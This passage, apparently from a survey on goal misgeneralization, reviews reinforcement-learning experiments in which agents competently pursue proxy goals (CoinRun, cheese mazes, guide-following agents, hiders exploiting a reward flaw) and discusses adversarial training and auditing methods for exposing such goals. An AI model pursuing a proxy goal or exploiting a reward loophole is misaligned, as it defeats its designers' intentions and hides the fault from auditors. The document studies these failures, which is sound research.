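AdA's goal is also harder to identify than those of the earlier XLand agents because, unlike them, AdA receives its previous reward as an input at each step. It might pursue the goal in its formula and use the reward only to check its progress, or it might pursue whatever has raised the reward and use the formula as a hint about where to start. In every task Bauer and colleagues describe, the formula and the reward agree, so both kinds of agent would behave in much the same way. An auditor could test which kind AdA is by giving it a formula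 about a black cube while rewarding it for holding a yellow one, and recording which cube it holds in later trials.

AdA can also learn from demonstrations. In one experiment, an expert agent controlled AdA's body during the first trial while AdA observed, and AdA did better in later trials than it did without this help. The expert always pursued the goal in AdA's formula. If the expert had demonstrated a different goal, AdA's next trial would have shown whether it follows the formula or copies what it has just seen.

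## When do agents trained in varied worlds learn the wrong goal?

The agent that learned to visit coloured spheres by following a guide copied the guide's mistakes when DeepMind researchers gave it the test that AdA lacked. It had practised in many different generated worlds, so variety alone did not give it the goal that its reward described. Simpler games show why, because researchers controlled exactly what varied in them and what stayed the same.

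### Four games with a misleading pattern

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels, typically for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In the training levels, reward coincided with another feature, such as a place or a colour. The researchers broke that link in the test levels.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did in the test |
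|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: get past enemies and obstacles to a coin | Coin always at the far right, beside a wall | Coin anywhere within reach | Ran to the far right and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | One yellow diagonal line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
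| Keys and chests: opening a chest earns reward and uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles to the end of the level, so it had kept its skills. The researchers separately counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck as capability failures. The cheese agent also found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the wrong place.

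The third game is a failure only if the designers wanted lines. The agent had seen only yellow lines in training, so it had no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered.

The keys agent had learned to collect keys as if they were its goal, rather than a means to its reward. Keys were scarce in training, so picking one up was nearly always worthwhile. In the test, half the keys were useless, and collecting them delayed the reward from the remaining chests.

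The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end, since both produce the same behavior in a normal level. To distinguish them, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent continued past the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it, which supports the explanation that it had learned to move right.

The policy and the value function had learned different proxies, even though they shared most of their early layers. The value function rated situations at the end of the level highly whether or not a coin was visible, and its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. An auditor who treated the value function as a record of the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop there.

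### Which kind of variety helps

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in a new setting, and there must be a proxy goal. Variety therefore helps make the failure possible, because an agent that has memorized one route has no general skill to apply to the wrong goal.

Variety also helps to prevent the failure when it makes the proxy costly, as the moved crate did in the warehouse. If a share q of the training levels are distinguishing worlds, and pursuing the proxy loses L points on average in each of them, the average cost over all levels is

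gap = q × L

In the original CoinRun experiment q was 0, so the gap was 0 and would have stayed 0 even with a billion levels. Similarly, an agent trained on thousands of random mazes with the cheese always in the same corner can learn to solve mazes, but it can't learn from them that the cheese matters. When the gap is zero, the outcome depends on which goal the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage when they rely on simpler features or yield reward more often than the intended goal.

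The researchers then placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. The coin was worth 10 points, so an agent that ignored its position would lose at most 0.2 points per level on average. Even so, the failure became much rarer, though it did not disappear, and it became rarer still as they moved more coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level, yet it learned to collect coins anywhere.

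Teaching the agent to seek the cheese was harder. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that L was small. An agent that heads for the corner passes close to cheese a few squares away, so it loses little reward by having the wrong goal. Whether training corrects the goal depends on how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy in the distinguishing worlds, as well as how common those worlds are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since studied training methods that give rare distinguishing worlds more weight.

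An experiment with the same maze suggests that a better reward can't replace training worlds that separate the intended goal from other goals. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed a partly trained agent's runs to the language model GPT-4 and asked what might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese could not be told apart from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 repeatedly choose the better of two runs, and built a new reward function from its choices. They used this reward when they resumed training in the original mazes.

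The new reward improved the agent's test results for seven of the ten region sizes tried. It did not help when the cheese was always in exactly the same corner, because it could penalize going to the corner only when the cheese was elsewhere, which never happened in those training mazes.

### Following a guide into penalties

The sphere-visiting agent is closer to population training, because it learned alongside another player. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained it at DeepMind in generated landscapes with bumps and obstacles (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The agent earned +1 for each sphere it entered in the right order and −1 for each wrong one. The order changed every episode, and only the other player, a scripted expert, had access to it. With five spheres, an agent choosing an order at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

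Trying orders out is therefore costly. In a later account of the work, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, report that an agent trained without an expert simply learned to avoid the spheres. An agent with an expert can follow it and remember the route. The researchers measured how much an agent gained from the expert with the formula

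CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's score, and the three A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, and present for the first half only. If an agent can only follow the expert, its scores are E, 0 and E/2, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. It gives 1 for an agent that also remembers the route perfectly and 0 for one that never needs the expert.

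In a small, flat world without obstacles, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the expert, then to nearly 1 as it learned to remember. The measure then fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order by experiment. The agent ended up more efficient than the expert. When a program gradually enlarged the training worlds, the agent never reached this last stage, and the measure stayed above 0.7.

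The final agent trained in worlds that varied in many more ways, including the expert's speed and how often it disappeared. The program made the worlds more varied when the measure rose above 0.85 and less varied when it fell below 0.75, which kept the agent on tasks where the expert was useful. Here more variety went with more dependence on the expert. The worlds never included an expert that didn't know the right order, which was the one variation that would have separated the two goals.

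In one episode from the developers' own tests, the guide showed a wrong route and then vanished, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. In another, the guide showed the right route for half the episode and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent switched too. The agent received its previous reward as an input, so it had the information to notice the penalties.

The second episode is the stronger evidence of a wrong goal because the agent had already seen the right route, and other tests showed that it could continue a route from memory after the expert left. It had the skill to keep earning reward but followed the guide instead. In the first episode, the agent may have known of no better option, since it could not solve the task without a guide.

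Whether this was a mistake still depends on the standard used. The agent failed by the standard of its reward, which was for the right order. But the researchers wanted an agent that learns from others, and the program that chose its worlds kept it reliant on the expert. They nonetheless class the behaviour as "objective misgeneralisation" and blame the near-perfect experts. They suggest adding clumsy experts and experts with other objectives, which would teach an agent when not to follow. They also suggest replacing scripted experts with earlier generations of agents, as in XLand and AlphaStar's league. Earlier generations would presumably make mistakes, which might have the same benefit, but the researchers did not test either idea.

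### When competence changes the situation

An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14 × 14 grid earns +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and the shield instead. Picking up a shield earns no reward.

Some agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were valuable. The researchers then let them play for 200 steps. The agents destroyed the monsters, which made shields useless, but they kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Their behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters", so a goal can be partly misgeneralized. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the grid without monsters,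 and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

Tree Gridworld has no episodes at all. The agent earns +1 for each tree it chops, and it keeps learning in a world that never resets. With n trees standing, out of a maximum of ten, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × ln(1 + n)/ln 11)

The chance that a new tree grows is 30% with ten trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. A clumsy agent can't exhaust the trees, so it gets more reward whenever it chops faster. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour until the agent becomes good at chopping. Once it did, it cleared most of its worlds and got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when few remained, and it usually kept between six and nine. When the researchers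 set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back after the agent had cleared them.

This resembles open-ended training, in which agents keep changing the conditions they learn under. But it is a less convincing example of a wrong goal, because an agent that wanted as much wood as possible in the long run might have done the same if it had never seen what happens when no trees are left.

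The companion post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* describes how much work some of these demonstrations took. In early versions of Monster Gridworld, agents ran away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. The sphere-visiting agent needed no such adjustments, because its developers had built it for another purpose. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary training.

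### Is "goal" too strong a word?

A sceptic could describe these agents without mentioning goals, saying only that the CoinRun agent has learned to press "right" and the maze agent responds to yellow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adapts a rule from animal psychology and recommends against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains its behaviour well enough. As a warning, the paper gives the example of rats that appeared to distinguish colours by sight but were using smell.

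Some of the evidence favours the sceptic. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the keys agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. That looks more like attraction to a picture of a key than a plan to gather keys. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examined the choice between the gem and the line by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The agents' apparent preference for colour came from detecting the target through one of the image's colour channels, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the training and changing only the random seed could produce a different preference. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no apparent reason.

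Describing an agent as having a goal is useful if the description predicts what the agent will do in untested situations. For example, "reach the far right, using whatever jumps that takes" predicts much more about how an agent gets past an enemy than "press right" does. A shortcut can explain how an agent recognizes its target without explaining how the agent reaches it so skilfully.

Brown and Young ran a harder test of prediction with 108 maze agents and 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object an Elo rating for each agent, treating every choice between two objects as a match. Ratings fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. One list of ratings per agent could not have predicted the choices this well if the agents had been reacting haphazardly to each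 new pair.

The researchers also predicted preferences from training history alone. Their model gives each colour and shape a value, and adds the two to get an object's value. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target. In a simplified version with a target of 4, every feature starts at 0 and learns equally fast:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
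| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Red is already worth 2, so the red ring needs only 2 more points in the second stage. Ring therefore ends up at 1, which is less than cross, even though the second stage did not reward crosses. Given a choice between a black cross and a black ring, this agent should favour the cross, although its latest reward was for a ring.

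In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model uses the same 57 parameters for 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted these parameters to agents with one stage of training, the model predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the model captures what an agent has trained on better than the order of its training.

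These results justify using the word "goal" for modest predictions about agents in small mazes, but they do not establish general laws about what networks prefer. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, while Langosco and colleagues' agent chose by colour. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history, so they could not measure how much preferences vary with the random seed.

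### What carries over to leagues and populations

Nearly all these agents learned alone from a single fixed reward. The sphere-visiting agent had a co-player, but the co-player was scripted and never learned. No published experiment up to 2026 appears to show clearly that an agent from self-play, a league or population-based training was competently pursuing the wrong goal. KataGo's early passing is a possible example, but miscounting could explain it.

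Most related work on multi-agent training concerns other failures. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) and *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) describe agents that have trouble with unfamiliar partners, as in the *Overcooked* experiments. Agents can have this trouble without having learned a wrong goal. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that when only the winning agent gets credit, training teaches agents "to want selection, not system success". In that case the reward is at fault, because an agent that seeks selection has learned the goal it was rewarded for.

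Even in varied training, if two goals lead to the same results in every world and against every opponent the agent meets, neither reward nor selection can favour one over the other. The rest of the argument is inference.

A league's opponents may produce distinguishing worlds that no designer thought of. An exploiter gains by beating the main agent, so it has an incentive to find situations where the main agent's proxy goal makes it lose, but not to expose a proxy that never does. In capture the flag, players drop flags in the open, which separates the goal "reach the flag" from "reach the opponents' base". "Capture as many flags as possible" and "win" are much harder to separate, because more captures nearly always mean more wins.

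Copying agents during training could spread an accidental preference through the whole population. If a random seed decides whether an agent prefers colour or shape, and each is equally likely, the chance that 30 separately trained agents all share a preference is about one in 500 million. But 30 agents descended from one ancestor may all agree because they inherited its preference. An auditor should not count a population's members as independent evidence, and would learn more by repeating the whole training run.

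When rewards change, an agent can also keep a value it learned under an old reward, as in the red ring example. Langosco and colleagues also note that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into their formal framework. One reason is that an agent may get low reward in a test only because its opponent is strong.

A direct experiment could use a smaller league than AlphaStar's. Researchers could train a small population to play capture the flag on maps where a red pillar always stands beside each flag, and then move the pillars. An agent that runs past a flag in plain view to reach the pillar would be a clear case of learning the wrong goal. Comparing this population with agents trained separately on the same maps, without copying between them, would show whether selection makes the mistake more or less common.

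## Does choosing training worlds adversarially prevent the wrong goal?

Designers who suspect a particular proxy goal can add worlds to training by hand where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. When nobody suspects the proxy, a program may still find such worlds by searching for ones where the agent earns much less reward than it could.

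Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this kind of training unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Developers specify only what can vary, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a second process picks worlds to suit the agent's current abilities. The process is adversarial when it picks worlds where the agent's regret is high. Researchers developed these methods to make agents more capable, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested whether the methods also prevent wrong goals.

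### Average return and worst-case regret

Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in world θ. Ordinary training draws worlds at random from a fixed mix, which researchers call domain randomization, and looks for the policy with the highest average return:

maximize over π: E[V(π; θ)], with θ drawn from the training mix

In the same notation, the regret of a policy in a world is:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

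Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest:

minimize over π: max over θ of G(π; θ)

Suppose every world offers 1 point and 1% of worlds are distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy earns 1 in ordinary worlds and 0 in distinguishing ones, so it averages 0.99. If training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best average, this agent passes. An adversary that shows the agent only distinguishing worlds exposes a regret of 1, fifty times the tolerance.

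An adversary that minimized the agent's return would be much less useful than one that maximized regret. Dennis and colleagues point out that it could build mazes with no route to the exit, where every agent scores 0 and none learns anything. Regret in such a maze is also 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not favor it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a return-minimizing adversary in mazes where the agent has to find cheese. In most of their set-ups, about 80% of the mazes it selected had cheese that the agent could not reach, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes.

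### How programs find high-regret worlds

These programs usually have to estimate regret, as MADRID did. PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues' method, does so with a second agent. One network builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, play it. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Training rewards the builder and the antagonist for increasing this difference and the protagonist for reducing it. In a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had trained on, protagonists reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary reached it in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never did.

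*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a method that stores worlds from a random generator instead of building its own. It returns most often to worlds with a high score or those it has not used for a long time. The method originally based the score on the errors of the agent's value function. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) replaced this score with estimates of regret. They also stopped training the agent in new random worlds, using these only to decide which to store. The agent trained on less data, but this robust version had a theoretical guarantee that the original lacked.

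ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds editing to replay. It makes small random changes to stored worlds, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited worlds that have high estimated regret.

All three methods have a similar guarantee. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. But training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

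### What the theorems establish

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved one theorem about average return and another about regret. Both allow for imperfect training by applying to any policy within a tolerance ε of the best.

The theorem about average return assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. Call a world distinguishing if following the proxy there can reduce the return by more than C, and let α and β be the shares of distinguishing worlds during and after training. If α is at most the training tolerance ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly afterwards, and falls short of the best average return by more than βC. The policy constructed in the proof follows the proxy in every world. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing world and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. The theorem does not show that training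 will find such a policy.

The theorem about regret shows that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has an average return within ε of the best possible in any mix of the same worlds. The proof assumes the agent can observe which world it is in, so some policy plays every world perfectly and the minimum worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every world, and therefore in every mix of worlds.

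The tolerance is far stricter in the theorem about regret. An agent within 0.02 of the best average can fail completely in 2% of worlds, while an agent whose worst-case regret is 0.02 can't fail badly in any. The theorem rules out capability failures as well as wrong goals because it assumes that training has already produced an agent that plays well everywhere. Experiments are needed to show how close real training comes to this.

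The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some worlds hide the exit behind one of two identical doors and the agent has time to try only one. The best it can do is guess, with an expected regret of 0.5. The adversary may keep showing these worlds, where the agent can't improve, while a proxy goal that causes a regret of 0.3 in other worlds goes uncorrected. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that learning does stagnate in this way. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps improving the agent in the remaining worlds.

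Capture-the-flag and XLand agents see their worlds in first person and cannot observe what other players intend, so some of their regret is unavoidable. An adversary that looks for high regret could therefore keep choosing worlds where the agent cannot reduce its regret any further.

### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid, based on the games that Langosco and colleagues had used.

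| Task | What training rewards | Proxy goal | Distinguishing worlds | Share needed when worlds are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese can be anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish are placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

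They varied the share of distinguishing worlds from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and then tested the agents only in distinguishing worlds. The last column shows roughly how common these worlds had to be before ordinary training taught the intended goal. The failures below that share were not capability failures, because agents still did well in ordinary worlds and were good at reaching the corner or the dish in the test. In keys and chests, they carried more keys than they could use.

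The study compared ordinary training with robust replay and ACCEL, and ran each adversarial method with two estimates of regret. One subtracted the agent's current average return in a world from the highest return it had ever achieved there. The other used the exact best possible return, which is practical to calculate in a small maze but not in most games.

In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every adversarial method taught the intended goal when 1% of worlds were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three tasks, even when only one world in 100,000 was distinguishing. Robust replay with the best-so-far estimate was the least robust of the adversarial methods. Replay can't return to a distinguishing world until the generator has produced one, and few enter its store when they are rare. ACCEL needs only one, because it can make many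 variants of it by moving walls and the agent's starting point.

Adversarial training took about twice as long for the same number of learning steps, because the program also had to test worlds before choosing them. Spending the extra time on ordinary training was less effective. In the cheese-on-a-dish worlds, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the wrong goal than 200 million steps of most adversarial methods.

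The shares in the table are specific to the agents tested. In the dish task, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the proxy easier to learn. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when worlds that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal were rare. The extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. This is good evidence that choosing training worlds adversarially can overcome a bias towards the proxy that designers might not know about.

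Average scores can hide remaining faults. The researchers took one agent from each corner-task set-up and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Some agents had blind spots, squares where they failed to get the cheese. An auditor who tested only a few positions could miss them.

### When the agent's own scores set the standard

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the best-so-far estimate did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing worlds have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by chance. The best return so far was therefore often well below the best possible, and the adversary showed these worlds no more often than random choice would have.

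In an example with invented numbers, a distinguishing world has three chests, but the agent spends so long collecting keys that it opens only two in every attempt. Its best and average scores are both 2, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 1. In an ordinary world, it opens three chests in half its attempts and two in the rest. Its best score is 3 and its average is 2.5, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The adversary therefore shows the ordinary world again and drops the distinguishing world, which would have corrected the goal.

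The agent's wrong goal has lowered the standard by which the program judges it. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the general problem that the agent's behaviour determines what information the program has for choosing the next worlds. PAIRED's second agent offers some protection, but only if it behaves differently from the first. If both agents head for the corner and miss the cheese elsewhere, their scores are equal and the estimated regret is 0. PAIRED can also exaggerate regret. Jiang and colleagues found that in a racing game it often built simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

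XLand's task filter may have had a similar fault, because it could reject the tasks that would correct a wrong goal. No published experiment tests this inference, but invented numbers illustrate how large the effect could be.

Suppose the agent follows a proxy and 1% of proposed tasks are distinguishing. The filter accepts 20% of ordinary tasks but only 0.2% of distinguishing ones, where the agent usually scores no better than a random policy. The share of distinguishing tasks among those accepted is

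(0.01 × 0.002) / (0.01 × 0.002 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0001

The filter has reduced the share of tasks that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. An adversary that measured regret exactly would have given those tasks the highest possible score.

Other ways of choosing tasks could have the same effect. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides the common methods into those based on regret and those based on success. One success-based score is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of succeeding. It is highest for tasks the agent completes half the time and 0 for tasks it never completes, whether because the task is impossible or because the agent is pursuing something else.

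The effect might be smaller in practice for two reasons. First, early in training, before an agent has settled on a proxy, it may reach the intended goal by luck often enough for the filter to keep distinguishing tasks. Second, the filter favours tasks of intermediate difficulty. If the cheese is two squares from the corner, an agent heading for the corner will sometimes run into it, so the filter may keep that task. These mild cases could become more common as ordinary tasks become too easy and drop out, though they correct a proxy only weakly.

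The corner maze would be a convenient place to test this. Researchers could train one group of agents with an XLand-style filter and another without it, and count the distinguishing worlds that each group trains in.

### Whose regret, and in which worlds?

An adversary can only choose worlds that the program can create. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary world into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL found distinguishing worlds and prevented the wrong goal even if the original mix had none. But someone still had to decide to allow those edits. Similarly, an XLand agent that wrongly assumes it can't get trapped would keep that assumption if the adversary never built an inescapable chasm.

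The method also needs a reward that is right in rare worlds, where designers are least likely to have checked it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption. If it fails, adversarial training could teach agents the designers' mistake more thoroughly. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, a hider that ran out of the play area still earned its reward for staying out of sight. Hiders that stayed inside and were caught would have had high regret under that reward, so an adversary would have kept showing them worlds where running away earned more reward.

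Population training raises a more basic problem, because regret is undefined until someone fixes the reward. Take the two invented capture-the-flag agents, A and B, who had different reward tables and were both five flags ahead with a minute left. Attacking earned −0.4 by A's table and 3.2 by B's, while guarding earned 0 by both. Their regrets are:

| Behaviour | Regret by A's table | Regret by B's table | Regret by match results |
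|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | 0 | 3.2 | About 0 |
| Attacking | 0.4 | 0 | About 0 |

An adversary would train both agents to attack if it used B's table and to guard if it used A's. If each agent's regret came from its own table, training would reinforce the differences between the agents. If tables also changed during training, the program would have to rescore its stored worlds after every change.

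If the designers want agents that win, the natural choice is to measure regret by match results. B would then have high regret in close matches where its attacks lose the game. But each match gives only one result, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* cites an argument that when rewards are sparse, regret estimates become noisy and correspond poorly to how often the agent succeeds. Estimating regret well would take many matches per world.

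Even with the right reward, regret does not distinguish a missed opportunity from damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recommends also comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened without the agent. Suppose one warehouse robot earns 9 points when the best robot would earn 10 and a warehouse with no robot would earn 0. A second robot earns 0 when the best robot and a warehouse with no robot would both earn 1. Each robot has a regret of 1, but only the second did worse than having no robot. An auditor who cares most about harm should therefore not rank an agent's failures by regret alone.

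The order in which an adversary shows worlds could matter too. Brown and Young found that when two training targets shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of training could significantly change which objects an agent preferred. An adversary that starts showing distinguishing worlds late might therefore leave more of the proxy in place than one that shows them from the start. An auditor could check this with a record of which worlds the agent trained in and when.

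### Choosing the opponent as well as the world

In a league or population, a world may expose a wrong goal only when a particular opponent is present. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, extended regret-based training to two-player games by choosing worlds and opponents together. Their example gives the agent's regret for each combination:

| Opponent | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average |
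|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that picks the worst world and the worst opponent separately chooses world 3 and opponent C, where regret is 0.4. Searching over combinations of world and opponent instead finds a regret of 0.6, in world 1 with opponent A.

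MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training, each with its own list of high-regret worlds. It usually trains the agent against the copy whose list contains the highest-regret world, but every copy has some chance of being chosen. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that with a single fixed world, this method becomes a version of AlphaStar's matchmaking that uses regret instead of the chance of winning.

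Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a laser-tag game and a car race, using levels designed by people and opponents the agents had not met. Its agents did better overall than agents trained with six combinations of existing methods, and they also beat specialists trained only on the test level. These tests measured skill and did not separate the intended goal from a proxy. In the car race, for example, agents earn reward for reaching each section of track, with more for arriving first. A driver that had learned only to stay ahead of the other car would do well in most races. Parking the other car at the start would expose this driver, because once ahead it would have no reason to finish the lap.

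The theoretical guarantee covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and it assumes a fixed reward and a single learning agent. Samvelyan and colleagues leave cooperative games and the training of several different agents to later work. The guarantee does not yet cover a population like the one that learned capture the flag, where teammates had different internal rewards.

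Using the agent's own past copies as opponents may also hide some wrong goals. Suppose an agent has learned to run to the red pillar beside each flag and ignores flags that players drop elsewhere. Its past copies ignore dropped flags too, so they never exploit this mistake by picking them up. If the agent's best score against them also comes from matches where it ignored dropped flags, its estimated regret will be too low. An exploiter trained separately to beat this agent could discover that it can take dropped flags unopposed.

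## Can behaviour alone show which goal an agent has?

An exploiter that wins by taking dropped flags has found a weakness, but whether that weakness counts as a wrong goal depends on the auditor's standard. Even with a fixed standard, there are mathematical limits on what an auditor can infer from behaviour about an agent's goal.

### What should the agent have pursued?

An auditor could judge an agent by the selection criterion, by its internal reward at the end of training, by the goal it receives in the episode, or by the designers' intention. These standards usually give the same verdict. For each one, the table gives a case in which the verdict depends on which standard the auditor uses.

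| Standard | Behaviour | Verdict by this standard | Verdict by another standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection criterion (winning) | Agent B, from the invented capture-the-flag example, attacks in a close match when guarding would win | Wrong goal | Right goal by B's own reward table, which gives more for tags than attacking costs |
| Internal reward at the end of training | Brown and Young's maze agents still head for a colour that earned reward only in the first stage | Wrong goal | Expected, given all the rewards they trained on |
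| Goal in the episode | KataGo passes early, although its input specifies rules that count every stone on the board | Wrong goal, unless it miscounted | Right goal by the way humans score the game |
| Designers' intention | Hiders run out of the play area with a box | Wrong goal | Right goal by their reward for staying out of sight |

The choice of standard also affects the remedy. Hiders that leave the map need a better reward or a fence, while an agent that ignores a good reward needs different training worlds. The designers' intention probably matters most to anyone deciding whether to use the agent, but designers seldom describe it in enough detail to settle an odd case. An auditor should therefore state the standard along with the verdict, and also describe the behaviour in terms that don't depend on the standard and that anyone can check, such as "B attacks when guarding would win".

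### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function that explains an agent's actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies the main obstacle as "degeneracy", which means that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

The extreme case is a constant reward. If a robot earns 5 points at every step whatever it does, all policies have the same return, so going to the exit and walking into a wall are both optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no number of further observations can rule out a constant reward. But a constant reward doesn't predict what the robot will do, so an auditor who judges goals by how well they predict behaviour can ignore it.

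Amin and Singh also set aside differences of scale, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They focus on rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every world observed so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other world.

In a world with 100 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. An agent's exact action probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the other 100 can take any values if the agent mixes some randomness into its choices in a known way. For such an agent, any guess about how valuable each state is yields exactly one reward function that explains the observed behaviour.

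### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a way to change a reward function drastically without changing the best policy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on then collects an extra return of

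[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

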